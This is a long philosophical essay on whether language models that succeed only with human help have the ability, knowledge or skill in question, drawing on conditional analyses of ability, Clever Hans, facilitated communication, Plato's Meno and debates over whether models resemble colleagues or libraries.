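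Gilbert Ryle and several later philosophers linked ability to success rather than to trying. On one version of this view, an ability is a disposition to do something successfully when one does it at all. This can credit people with abilities they lack. Usain Bolt can't run 100 metres in under five seconds, but if he ever did, he would have done so successfully. Romy Jaster later proposed that someone has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. Whether a model that needs help has an ability in this sense depends on whether the relevant situations include ones with a helper, which the definition doesn't specify.

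### Knowing how without being able

According to the view usually associated with Ryle, knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson think instead that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge. For example, they think that knowing how to ski is knowing, about some way of skiing, that it is a way for oneself to ski.

Their view fits the case of a retired ski instructor who is no longer physically able to ski but can still teach others. It seems natural to say that she knows how to ski. Defenders of Ryle's link between know-how and ability reply that she keeps the ability in a weaker sense, because she would succeed in some relevant circumstances, such as if her body were still strong. Another proposal is that "knows how" has two meanings, only one of which implies ability.

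A language model that explains a method correctly but can't carry it out resembles the instructor, except that the instructor once skied and her body stops her now. The model that defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write one had everything it needed to produce the words. Stanley and Williamson's view also requires more than a correct explanation, because the model would have to know a way for *it* to do the task, and a method that works for a person with pen and paper may not work for a model.

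Skill may require more than either know-how or ability. Ellen Fridland argues that skilled people can adjust what they are doing to suit their overall goals, which she calls strategic control. The research agents that gave up promising hypotheses after small tests could run experiments, but they had too little of this control. A person who tells such an agent when to change course supplies part of the skill of research, even if the agent runs all the experiments.

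### The conditional analysis of model abilities

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin have adapted the conditional analysis to machine learning. They take a language model to be the trained network alone and treat everything else about a test as background conditions, including the prompt, the tools, and the procedure that picks each token from the network's probabilities.

They explain the parts of their account with the example of a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Each vase he examines is a query, an occasion to show the ability. The lighting and the time he has with each vase are background conditions. For a model, a query might be a pair of numbers to add, which the prompt turns into an input such as "What is 23 + 34?"

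One right answer isn't enough to show an ability, because it may have been a guess. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Such a program can't prove theorems, even though it could produce a correct proof by chance. They therefore require reliable success across many queries. The required reliability depends on the ability, and even one success may be a concern if the ability is dangerous.

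Some machine-learning researchers have similar definitions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) says a model is capable of a task if its probability of solving it exceeds a threshold, chosen to exclude lucky guesses. A high threshold would have the odd result that Bolt is not able to run at his own record speed. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) says one failure shouldn't be taken to show that a model lacks a capability, since the question may be ambiguous or the software may misread the answer. It defines a capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar test items.

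Harding and Sharadin argue that reliable success is not enough either. Kevin may have seen all these vases before and memorised which were forgeries. Or he may be sorting them by wear, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the most worn, so that his success is a coincidence. BERT similarly did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but it relied largely on shortcuts, such as answering yes when the sentences shared many words. It did worse on examples designed to defeat those shortcuts.

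To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition that does the work of "trying" in the older analysis. Let $T$ mean that the model's output is best explained as aimed at doing X, and let $S$ mean that the model succeeds in doing X. Their conditional analysis of model abilities (CAMA) is then:

$$\text{M can do X} \iff \text{for some background conditions } B,\ \text{“if } T \text{, then } S\text{” reliably holds across queries}$$

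They use the word "try" for convenience, without claiming that models really try to do things, and suggest a behavioural test for it. An output is aimed at X if changing the input in ways that matter to X changes the output, and changing the input in other ways doesn't.

Their main example is the sum 23 + 34. A model may answer 57 because it added the numbers, because it was following an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, or because it was following an instruction to pick a random number between 50 and 60. The table shows what to expect in each case when the question changes.

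| Instruction before "What is 23 + 34?" | Answer if 23 becomes 24 | Answer if "+" becomes "plus" | Best explanation of the original 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | Adding the numbers |
| Output 57 | 57 | 57 | Repeating the requested number |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Any number in the range | Any number in the range | Picking at random |

Only the first row shows the right pattern. In the second, the answer doesn't respond to a change that matters to addition, and in the third, it may respond to an irrelevant change. A researcher can also test the rival explanation, that the model is just repeating a number, by telling it to output 12. If that explanation is right, the model should answer 12.

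A model can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose it never carries, so that it gives 52 for 27 + 35. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so they are aimed at addition even though many are wrong. A refusal to answer isn't aimed at addition, so it is excluded under CAMA. To evaluate a model, researchers would try several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs that weren't aimed at the task, and check whether the rest were reliably correct under at least one set. If they had to discard nearly everything, they should be cautious about the result.

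This separates two ways a prompt can help. Putting worked examples in the prompt may get the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it does. Training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it attempt them less often, so on this view the ability remains. But if training left the model unable ever to attempt them, it would be like the man who can't bring himself to take a red sweet, and CAMA might still imply that it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that Mandelkern and colleagues' revision could deal with this case.

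They also accept that the behavioural test has limits. It can't distinguish two abilities that produce exactly the same behaviour. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant details to change. In such cases, researchers may have to look inside the network.

### When the background conditions include a helper

CAMA contradicts premise 1. It requires only that *some* background conditions lead to reliable success, not that those conditions exclude help. Its main difficulty is that a model could seem to have almost any ability if the conditions may include a person who supplies the steps.

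The difficulty is built into the definitions. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from queries to inputs. One such function takes two numbers, adds them, and writes an instruction to output the result:

$$(23, 34) \mapsto \text{“Output 57”} \qquad (24, 34) \mapsto \text{“Output 58”}$$

A model that can only copy would now give the right answer to every sum. It would seem to pass the behavioural test, because its answer changes when the numbers change but not when someone rewords the original question. The same would happen if a person worked out each sum and told the model the total.

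Harding and Sharadin answer this case by saying that CAMA excludes background conditions in which a model just repeats what the user has told it, because its output isn't then aimed at the task. To show that a model is only repeating the user, one has to change the help separately from the query. If the helper says 61 when the sum is 57, and the model answers 61, it was copying. The same test works when a mathematician splits a proof into tiny steps and dictates each one. If someone changed the theorem but not her instructions, the model would write the same lines, so it was following instructions and not trying to prove the theorem.

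The method is less decisive when both the helper and the model contribute. After the hint "check the second step", the corrected total depends on the numbers in the problem, so the model isn't copying. The total also depends on the hint, because the model might not have corrected the mistake without it. The output is clearly aimed at redoing the second step, and perhaps also at solving the whole problem. CAMA doesn't specify how much of a task the model must do itself before success counts as its own.

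Another way to deal with helpers is to count them as part of the system being tested. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if part of the scaffold stays fixed in every evaluation, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model. Elaborate scaffolding would then create a new system with its own abilities. Likewise, if a mathematician took part in every test, one could say that the abilities belonged to her and the network together. But this doesn't help when she takes part in only some of the tests, because her help is then still a background condition, and CAMA requires only one set of conditions in which the model succeeds. Harding and Sharadin also regard where a model ends as largely a matter of convention, so the choice of boundary can't show that one answer is correct.

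Harding and Sharadin also distinguish "M can do X" from "a user can do X with M". For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create it on its own. With this distinction, one can describe the mathematician's success without crediting the model with it. But both claims are sometimes true, and the distinction isn't enough to determine which of them a particular success supports. Harding and Sharadin leave the relation between the two for separate work.

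One possible rule would allow only help that could stay the same for every query. More time, a clearer format or the instruction "check every step" would qualify, because someone could provide them without looking at the problem. "Check the second step" would not, because the person giving the hint has to know where the mistake is. A model that needed this hint would show that it can redo a step when told which one is wrong, but not that it can solve four-step problems.

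This rule is a little too strict. An interpreter who translates each question into a language that the model reads well has to do something different every time, but she doesn't solve any of the problems. A better test would be whether working out the help requires doing part of the task. Translating the question doesn't require this, but finding the faulty step does. If a task has no clear parts, people may disagree about whether the helper has done some of it. Describing the help is then more informative than arguing over whether the model "can" do the task.

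### Measuring how an ability varies

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, draw on Harding and Sharadin's work but want more than a yes or no. They define a capability as a disposition whose expression depends on how demanding the task is. A propensity, by contrast, depends on incentives, such as whether a user seems to have a good reason for a harmful request. To measure either, researchers would estimate

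$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

where $v$ is the behaviour, $\pi$ stands for the relevant features of the situation, and $\theta$ for the properties of the system. For arithmetic, $\pi$ might include the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying is involved. Researchers would keep the system fixed, vary these features, and record how the probability of a correct answer changes.

The result is a curve or surface instead of a single score. Voudouris and colleagues compare an average score on a mathematics test to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping eight makeshift indicators into it, including a piece of chocolate and someone's hand. If five react, the tea's temperature would be reported as 62.5 per cent. That number would tend to rise with the heat of the tea, but it would also depend on which indicators were available.

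METR's time horizons are closer to what Voudouris and colleagues recommend, because METR rates a task's difficulty without using the model. But a task may take people a long time for many reasons, and the horizon doesn't show which of them causes the model to fail.

Voudouris and colleagues also insist that researchers name the system they are measuring. A fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, but the glass and box together are much harder to break. They apply this to "uplift" studies, in which people attempt something dangerous, such as hacking a computer system, with a model's help. The result depends on the people's skill, motivation and teamwork, perhaps more than on the model, so it is unclear whether such a study measures the model or the team.

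On this approach, a network's capabilities don't change when an expert starts or stops helping it. Researchers could also include help among the features in $\pi$, alongside the tools and time that Voudouris and colleagues already mention. They might then find, for instance, that a model usually solves two-step problems alone but needs to be told where its mistakes are to solve four-step ones. Users would learn more from such a result than from a verdict that the model can or can't do arithmetic.

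Help would be hard to measure in this way because there is no agreed unit for it, and a hint that is obvious to one system may be useless to another. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that even the causes of difficulty are largely unknown for language models. They present their proposal as a framework for future research, and their arithmetic example is an illustration rather than an experiment. The proposal also can't determine how high the curve must be before a model counts as able to do something, since that depends on why someone is asking.

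### Do only agents have abilities?

Some philosophers would reject all of these attempts because they think only agents have abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. By this definition, a glass has a disposition to break but no abilities. Some of an agent's powers aren't abilities either. The power to understand French, unlike the power to speak it, doesn't qualify because understanding a sentence typically isn't an action.

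If language models aren't agents, they have no abilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia's sense. But the encyclopedia offers its definition to mark out its topic, and grants that the boundaries of agency and action are disputed and probably vague. Other philosophers use "ability" more broadly. Vetter and Jaster count seeing, hearing and understanding French as abilities, even though people often exercise them without trying.

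Harding and Sharadin assume that current models are not agents and still think it makes sense to ask what they can do. People say that an enzyme is unable to digest certain proteins, or that warm air is able to hold more moisture than cold air, and these statements can be true or false. CAMA is meant to explain claims about what models can do, whether or not models are agents.

The narrower use of the word is still important. Clarke argues that when people discuss free will, they want to know whether an action is up to the agent, and a disposition to act in a certain way doesn't guarantee that. Helen Steward similarly thinks of abilities as powers either to do something or to refrain from it. A model could reliably solve equations even if it isn't up to the model whether to solve them. We may need this stronger notion to judge whether a model deserves credit or blame, but not to judge whether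 it can solve the equations.

A sceptic who relies on the narrower definition also no longer needs premise 1. If models have no abilities because they aren't agents, a model that solved every problem without human direction would have none either.

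## How can one tell whether human help reveals an ability or supplies it?

A helper can supply all the answers without realising it. This happened with a horse in Berlin and later with people who have autism, and in both cases researchers discovered this by controlling what the helper knew.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Hans, that seemed to add, read, name musical notes and work out dates. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission that included a vet, a circus manager and several schoolteachers found no trickery. Hans also answered some other people when von Osten was away, which made a deliberate trick unlikely.

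In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports asking the horse Hans questions to which nobody present knew the answer. To test reading, he used number cards that only Hans could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8 per cent of 49 tests, compared with 98 per cent of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 when they repeated the same sums knowing both numbers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test so that nobody could blame the failures on tiredness or strange surroundings.

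Hans also needed to see the questioner. When he wore large blinders, he was right in only 2 of the 35 tests in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, but in 89 per cent of the 56 in which he could. Pfungst noticed that questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right number, which made him stop. By making the same movements on purpose, Pfungst could get any number of taps he liked without asking a question.

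Hans lacked the abilities his audience saw in him, but he had a remarkable ability to react to movements that people missed even when they watched closely.

Poor controls could easily have hidden Hans's reliance on visual signs. In tests with smaller blinders, Pfungst couldn't tell in 39 of 108 cases whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans was right in 72 per cent of those 39. Von Osten counted them as cases in which Hans couldn't see, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual signs.

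An animal can depend on a person to set the task and still pass a well-controlled test. In 2004, researchers in Leipzig tested Rico, a border collie whose owners said he understood more than 200 words. They laid out ten objects in one room while Rico and his owner waited in another. The owner named an object, and Rico went next door to fetch it. He brought the right one 37 times out of 40. His owner told him what to fetch each time, but could not have guided his choice from another room.

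### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of someone with little or no speech while that person types or points to letters. Proponents claimed that this support showed many people with autism to be literate. In 1993, Wheeler and colleagues tested the claim with the twelve most competent users at an institutional autism programme. SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts* describes the design. The participants saw pictures of familiar objects and tried to type their names, either alone, with a facilitator who hadn't seen the picture, or with a facilitator who was looking at the same picture or a different one. They couldn't do the task alone. When the two pictures differed, every correct label named the one the facilitator had seen.

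The facilitators acted in good faith. According to the blog post *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, they believed firmly in the technique, and the results devastated them. Before the trial, nine of the twelve participants had seemed to type full sentences or hold long conversations with the facilitators' help.

Another trial that year, with 21 participants, had a similar result. Even after 20 hours of training, none of them showed unexpected literacy when the facilitators could neither see nor hear the questions. A systematic review, *Facilitated communication and authorship*, later concluded that the messages come from the facilitators.

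In newer versions of the technique, the facilitator holds a letter board or tablet and gives verbal prompts or gestures. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports that a review found 5,856 studies that mention such methods, but none that adequately tested who wrote the messages. Some proponents object that tests of authorship make people anxious and so more likely to fail. They prefer other evidence, such as where users look as they spell.

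Anxiety doesn't explain the results with different pictures. It can make people fail at things they can do, so an anxious participant might type nothing or the wrong word, but it wouldn't lead her to type the name of an object that only her facilitator had seen.

*Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* finds traces of both the user's and the facilitator's style in the finished texts, and infers that users aren't passive. It acknowledges that the mix of styles doesn't establish where the content came from.

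The controlled trials don't show that the participants understood nothing, since someone may recognise a cup without being able to type "cup". An answer supplied by a helper isn't evidence for or against the other person's knowledge.

### Help from a teacher

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates claims that his help only brings out what a pupil already knows. He draws a square with sides two feet long and asks an uneducated slave boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but then sees that this would give an area of sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits he doesn't know. Socrates then puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. The boy works out that each diagonal cuts a square in half, so the tilted square has an area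 of eight.

Socrates drew the diagonals, which was the hardest part of the solution, though he says he only asked questions and taught the boy nothing. The boy contributed less, but he did the counting, recognised that his answers were wrong, and followed the proof. The lesson shows that he could understand the solution, not that he could have found it. Even Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that the boy will come to know the answer if someone asks him the same questions many times and in different ways.

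The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that what a child can do with help should be measured separately from what she can do alone. He imagined two children who both solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old when working alone. With leading questions and demonstrations, one reaches the level of a twelve-year-old and the other only that of a nine-year-old. Vygotsky called the gap between what a child can do alone and what she can do with guidance the "zone of proximal development". He also noted that help has limits. A child who is stuck on an arithmetic problem may understand it at once when the teacher solves it on the blackboard, but she wouldn't understand a problem in higher mathematics however often she copied the solution.

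Vygotsky thought that help reveals what a child will soon be able to do alone. This doesn't apply to language models, because a conversation normally leaves a model's weights unchanged. A model that needs help in one conversation will need the same help in the next, unless someone retrains it or its scaffold stores the help it received.

Within a conversation, though, a model can build on earlier help. Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides studied this in 2025 by giving ChatGPT-4 the problem from the *Meno*. According to the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly*, they expected it to recognise the famous lesson and repeat Socrates's solution. Instead it used algebra and multiplied the length of the sides by √2. They tried and failed to lead it into the boy's first mistake, and it kept to algebra when they complained that its answer was only an approximation. It gave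 the diagonal solution only after they said they were disappointed that it couldn't give an "elegant and exact" answer.

That remark mentioned neither geometry nor diagonals, and ChatGPT could describe Plato's solution in full when asked about it, so the remark probably prompted the model to use something it had already stored. ChatGPT also refused to make the boy's mistake. This is further evidence that its answers didn't just follow its questioners, whereas Hans stopped tapping whenever someone's head moved.

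Next, the researchers asked ChatGPT to double the area of a rectangle without changing its proportions. It used algebra again, then wrongly claimed that no geometrical solution existed because the rectangle's diagonal doesn't give one. The American Mathematical Society's *Tony's Take October 2025* explains that they then taught it a solution using the diagonals of squares drawn on the rectangle's sides. When they later asked for a geometrical way to double an equilateral triangle, ChatGPT adapted this technique.

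The mathematician Tony Phillips, who wrote that account, considers the triangle a clear case of knowledge that the model gained from the conversation. But the researchers had supplied most of the idea. A square on one side of the triangle has a diagonal of the required length, so only a short step remained. ChatGPT might also have found the solution without the lesson. Asking about the triangle in several new conversations, without mentioning the rectangle, would have helped to settle this.

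### Prompting until the answer is right

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks that much of the apparent reasoning in conversations with language models is a Clever Hans effect. A model guesses, and a person who knows the right answer objects until the model produces it. She can guide the model without meaning to, by asking "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers. On Kambhampati's view, she deserves the credit for the final answer, and the method stops working when she can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

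Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four possible answers, but never repeats a rejected answer. If a person rejects each wrong answer and stops at the right one, the model will always succeed within four attempts.

In 2023, Kambhampati and two colleagues found something similar when they had GPT-4 revise its solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, in which connected points must have different colours. The content of the criticism made little difference. The results improved mainly because one of GPT-4's attempts was sometimes correct and a separate program identified it.

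This explains success well when there are few plausible answers, or when someone can check many attempts with little effort. It is less convincing for the "elegant and exact" remark. The researchers knew which solution they wanted, but rejecting an algebraic answer wouldn't lead a model to the diagonal unless it could already produce that solution.

### Obstacles that hide an ability

Kambhampati's argument is a reason not to give a model too much credit for what it does with help. People make the opposite mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call "auxiliary oversight", when they overlook a cause of failure that is separate from the ability being tested and that help may simply remove.

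In Hu and Frank's grammar tests, the obstacle was having to state which sentence was better. Millière and Rathkopf argue that this demand was auxiliary because it lowered the scores and because judging sentences explicitly is a different ability from keeping track of grammar.

Comparisons between people and models can also go wrong when only the people receive help. Lakretz and colleagues tested both on sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The keys that the man is holding are old". In the hardest cases, people did better. But Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models matched or outperformed the people, even on sentences with more nested clauses than the people had seen. A few examples can hardly have taught the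 models English grammar, so they probably just made the task clear.

What counts as auxiliary is less clear in a dispute about analogies. In a typical puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver must work out that MNO becomes MNQ because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and found that the models' scores fell, which they took as evidence that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that finding a letter's place in an unfamiliar alphabet requires counting, which language models do badly unless they can run a program.

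Millière and Rathkopf think counting could explain the gap. People have to keep track of steps too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet. If a model works out that the last letter must move two places and a program does the counting, the program hasn't supplied the analogy. But someone who thinks reasoning by analogy includes applying a rule in unfamiliar conditions could reasonably count the failure against the model. The dispute is partly about what the ability includes, and more experiments may not settle that part.

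Sometimes a model only needs more computation. There are theoretical reasons to think that a network of the usual kind can't solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer at once, because a single run allows too little computation. Writing out intermediate steps gives the network more. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2025 that a model did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when they let it write more before answering.

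Jonas Geiping and colleagues showed the same effect that year without any extra writing. They built a network that can repeat part of its internal processing before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone tried to put glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The network's top answer was "jars" after a few repetitions and changed to the correct one, "glow sticks", after more. Nobody had given it a hint, so the extra processing must have brought out something already in the network.

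Two processes inside a network can also interfere with each other. Researchers trained small networks to do modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. They found that a network could learn a general method and still make mistakes for a while because it had also memorised particular answers. Its results improved once further training removed the memorised answers.

These examples show that failure without help is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. But in other cases help may do more than remove obstacles, so one has to test the help itself.

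### Testing the help

Pfungst's main test also works for language models. The model gets help from someone who doesn't know the answer and can't look it up. If it does equally well with this person, its success didn't depend on the helper knowing the answer. Open research problems meet this condition automatically. When Filip Stappers guided Claude through Knuth's problem, he couldn't have given away the construction for odd m, because nobody had found one.

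The test controls what the helper knows at the start, not what she works out along the way. That didn't matter for Hans, because his questioners could only leak an answer they already had. But a mathematician who doesn't know how a proof goes may still work out the crucial step during the conversation and suggest it.

Giving exactly the same messages to a weaker model can help to show whether they supplied the ability. If a model that is normally bad at mathematics also finishes the proof, the messages probably contained most of the mathematical work. If only the stronger model finishes it, it must have contributed something that the weaker one couldn't. Similarly, what Vygotsky's child can do after a demonstration at the blackboard depends partly on what she already understands. Both models should also attempt the problem without help, because if the weaker one already has the ability, its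 success with the messages doesn't show that they supplied it. The weaker model may also fail for an auxiliary reason, such as misreading the messages.

Researchers can also replace specific hints with a fixed message, such as "check again", and send it after every answer, right or wrong. This removes the cue in Kambhampati's example, where an objection signals to the model that its answer was wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. After "check again", it corrects 15 of its 40 wrong answers but changes 10 of its 60 right answers to wrong ones, so it ends up with 65 correct. If a person had sent the message only after wrong answers, the model would have ended up with 75 correct. The ten extra correct answers would come from the person's knowledge of which answers were wrong.

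Fixed messages sometimes help, as Tsui's "Wait" and the repeated "Let me think." did. They may not be enough for harder work, since the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied didn't redesign their experiments even after receiving detailed reviews.

Finally, one can withdraw the help and see what the person or model can still do. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* says that the original aim of facilitated communication was to fade physical support as users became more proficient. If a user went on to type independently, that would be good evidence of her literacy, whatever had happened in earlier sessions.

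Withdrawing help from a language model means giving it a new problem of the same kind, since it could solve the old one by copying from the conversation. If it succeeds without help in a new conversation, it has the ability, and the earlier help wasn't essential. If it succeeds only later in the same conversation, it may have learned a method from the help, as with the triangle, or the help may have only clarified the task. If it fails as soon as the hints stop, the hints probably supplied part of the solution each time. This last result would be misleading if the researcher also removed something harmless, such as the examples in Lampinen's prompt, so it is best to withdraw one kind of help at a time.

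### Counting what a hint supplies

Often both the person and the model contribute, and in simple cases one can calculate how much information each of them supplied. In this invented example, a program consists of 16 files, one of which contains a fault. Before anyone looks, each file is equally likely to be the faulty one. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities, so finding the file takes four bits. If a person narrows the search to four files, and the model reliably finds the faulty one among them, each of them has supplied two:

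$$\underbrace{\log_2 16}_{\text{whole search: 4 bits}} = \underbrace{\log_2 \tfrac{16}{4}}_{\text{hint: 2 bits}} + \underbrace{\log_2 4}_{\text{model: 2 bits}}$$

The model has to find the file reliably because it would be right a quarter of the time by picking at random. If it does pick at random, and the person rejects three wrong files in turn, her rejections supply the remaining two bits:

$$\log_2 \tfrac{4}{3} + \log_2 \tfrac{3}{2} + \log_2 \tfrac{2}{1} = 2$$

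The person has then done the whole search, as Kambhampati would expect. Similarly, if a mistake is equally likely to be in any of four steps of a calculation, telling the model to "check the second step" supplies both bits of information needed to find it, and the model only has to redo that step.

The same arithmetic limits how much a person can contribute to a model's success by selecting among its answers. Choosing the best of 32 answers supplies at most five bits of information. If only one in a million random answers would be correct, finding a correct one takes about 20 bits, so about 15 must have come from the model.

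However, the count does not account for what the model had already worked out. If it had narrowed the search to the same four files by itself, the hint gave it no new information. If it had been looking in the wrong place, the hint supplied more than two bits. For example, if the model had given the correct file only a 1 in 64 chance of containing the fault, and the hint raised this to 1 in 4, the hint supplied four bits.

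The number of bits also doesn't measure how much skill was involved. Ruling out eight of the 16 files because they contain only documentation supplies one bit and takes no expertise. Choosing between the last two files also supplies one bit, but it might take an expert all day. The model's 15 bits in the example above could include a lot of easy work, such as writing sentences that make sense. Advice about method is even harder to count. "Run the program with an empty file" may be the most useful advice anyone gives, even though it rules out none of the files.

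A more basic problem is that the number of bits in a hint doesn't measure how much work it saves. A model that can read all 16 files already has all the information it needs to find the fault, just as someone who has the axioms of arithmetic has everything needed to prove a theorem. Strictly speaking, the hint supplies nothing the model couldn't work out, so it only saves work. A hint that saves a minute may contain as many bits as one that saves a year. For problems like these, it may be more informative to measure how much more time, or how many more attempts, the model needs to succeed without the hint.

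## Is a directed model more like a colleague or a reference book?

A research assistant works on a problem that her professor chose, and she redoes the parts he marks as wrong. Nobody takes this to show that she knows nothing. People who defend language models against the sceptical argument often appeal to this comparison, which amounts to an argument of its own:

1. A research assistant works under direction, since other people choose and word her problems and correct her work.
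2. She still knows things and has skills.
3. So working under direction doesn't rule out knowledge or skill.

A sceptic may reply that the assistant could use most of her knowledge without the professor, for example to explain her subject to a friend. This is true, but the sceptic then has to show that the model would fail without human direction. Pointing out that people direct its work is not enough, because a model may hand a decision to a person even when it could manage alone, as the maze game showed.

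The comparison holds only if the model needs no more help than a real assistant might get. If the professor had to dictate every line of the assistant's proofs, people would stop saying that the assistant could prove theorems.

Psychologists who study teams also accept that a team member can work under direction. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) applies a classification of human teams to 53 papers on teams that include an AI system. In that classification, a team may have one designated leader, or a manager outside it who sets its goals. This literature distinguishes teammates from tools mainly by whether the members depend on each other's actions, and whether someone formed the team on purpose and for more than one exchange. But the papers apply the term "team" to very different arrangements, such as a person and an AI system checking faces at the door of a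 restricted building, and two people and an AI system flying a photography mission. Calling a model a teammate therefore gives little information about what it knows.

### Knowledge that rests on other people's work

Scientists can depend on one another more deeply than an assistant depends on her professor. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment needed several specialities, and no single author could have carried it out. Some wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the paper. Hardwig thought that either each physicist can know the result without having most of the evidence for it, or the group knows the result and none of its members does.

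On the first option, each physicist is like the patient who learned her blood group from a nurse, and a model that relies on a mathematician's lemma could be in the same position. On the second option, neither the model nor any of the physicists knows the result alone.

Jennifer Lackey challenges virtue theorists who define knowledge as true belief for which the believer deserves credit. In her example, Morris arrives at a railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city well and gives him perfect directions. Morris now knows the way, but the passer-by deserves most of the credit for his being right. If virtue theorists require a lot of credit, they have to deny that Morris knows the way, but if they require only a little, they have to count Smith's lucky conclusion in Gettier's case as knowledge, since Smith also reasoned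 sensibly from his evidence.

John Greco replies with an example from football. Ted receives a brilliant pass in front of an open goal and taps the ball in. The player who passed it deserves more praise, but Ted still deserves credit for the goal. He would deserve none if he had been looking the other way and the ball had bounced in off his head.

Greco's two cases fit directed models well. Suppose a mathematician suggests the crucial lemma and the model completes the proof. If the model would have noticed that a slightly different lemma didn't work, it resembles Ted when he kicks the ball into the open goal. If it would have written the same confident ending whatever she suggested, it resembles Ted when the ball bounces off his head.

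Lackey and Greco disagree about what credit is, but both accept that someone can know something when other people did most of the work. How much of the work a model did is therefore a poor guide to whether it knows the result. For example, a student who follows a proof on the blackboard knows the theorem afterwards but deserves no credit for discovering it.

### Libraries and librarians

An encyclopedia contains more true statements than any assistant could remember, and anyone who opens it at the right page will find the right answer, but it knows nothing. So supplying right answers isn't enough for knowledge.

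This is consistent with the argument about the research assistant. The assistant shows that a system can know things while working under direction, and the encyclopedia shows that a system can give good answers without knowing anything. Deciding which comparison fits language models requires finding something the assistant has and the encyclopedia lacks, then checking whether models have it.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that language models are like encyclopedias. She calls them a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, name this view "bibliotechnism" and ask whether it can explain what models do. Unlike a librarian, a library has no beliefs or intentions. If models are like libraries, their words can have only derivative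 meaning, inherited from words that people wrote.

Hattangadi and Schoubye also raise the obvious difficulty that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald answer it by imagining a very simple program that takes a sentence such as "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another drawn at random from a collection of texts. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, even though the program has no beliefs. The name gets its meaning from the texts, and the sentence keeps the grammatical structure of the original. A program that printed single words at random might very rarely produce the same sentence by chance, but they judge that it wouldn't be meaningful. A language model responds to the structure of its training text in far more complicated ways than the name-swapping program does, so its new sentences can inherit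 their meaning too.

The library view survives up to this point, but Lederman and Mahowald think it faces a more serious problem because models can apparently invent names for things they have just created. Suppose a user asks a model to write three short programs and name each one. The model calls one "Quillfern" and later says that Quillfern has a bug. No text in the training data uses "Quillfern" for that program, so the name can't have inherited its reference from there. If a person had done this, we could simply say that she made something, named it, and intended to refer to it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that defenders of the library view can explain such cases only by making the view much more complicated.

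Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that a model's use of new names proves that it has beliefs. They rely on interpretationism, which attributes beliefs to a system when doing so makes sense of its behaviour. Someone who gives that theory some chance of being right should count new names as some evidence of beliefs, while someone who rejects it entirely can ignore them. A defender of the library view, on which models only pass on what people have written, might reply that a new name refers to something only because the user reads it and starts to use it. But an agent that works for hours may name its files and refer back to them many times before anyone reads those names, so this reply doesn't cover every case.

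Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", which can know, believe, desire and wonder about things. They argue from the everyday description of chatbots as answering questions, and consider it plausible that, for any system, answering a question draws on knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and acting involves intention. They accept that models make mistakes and invent facts, but point out that people do too.

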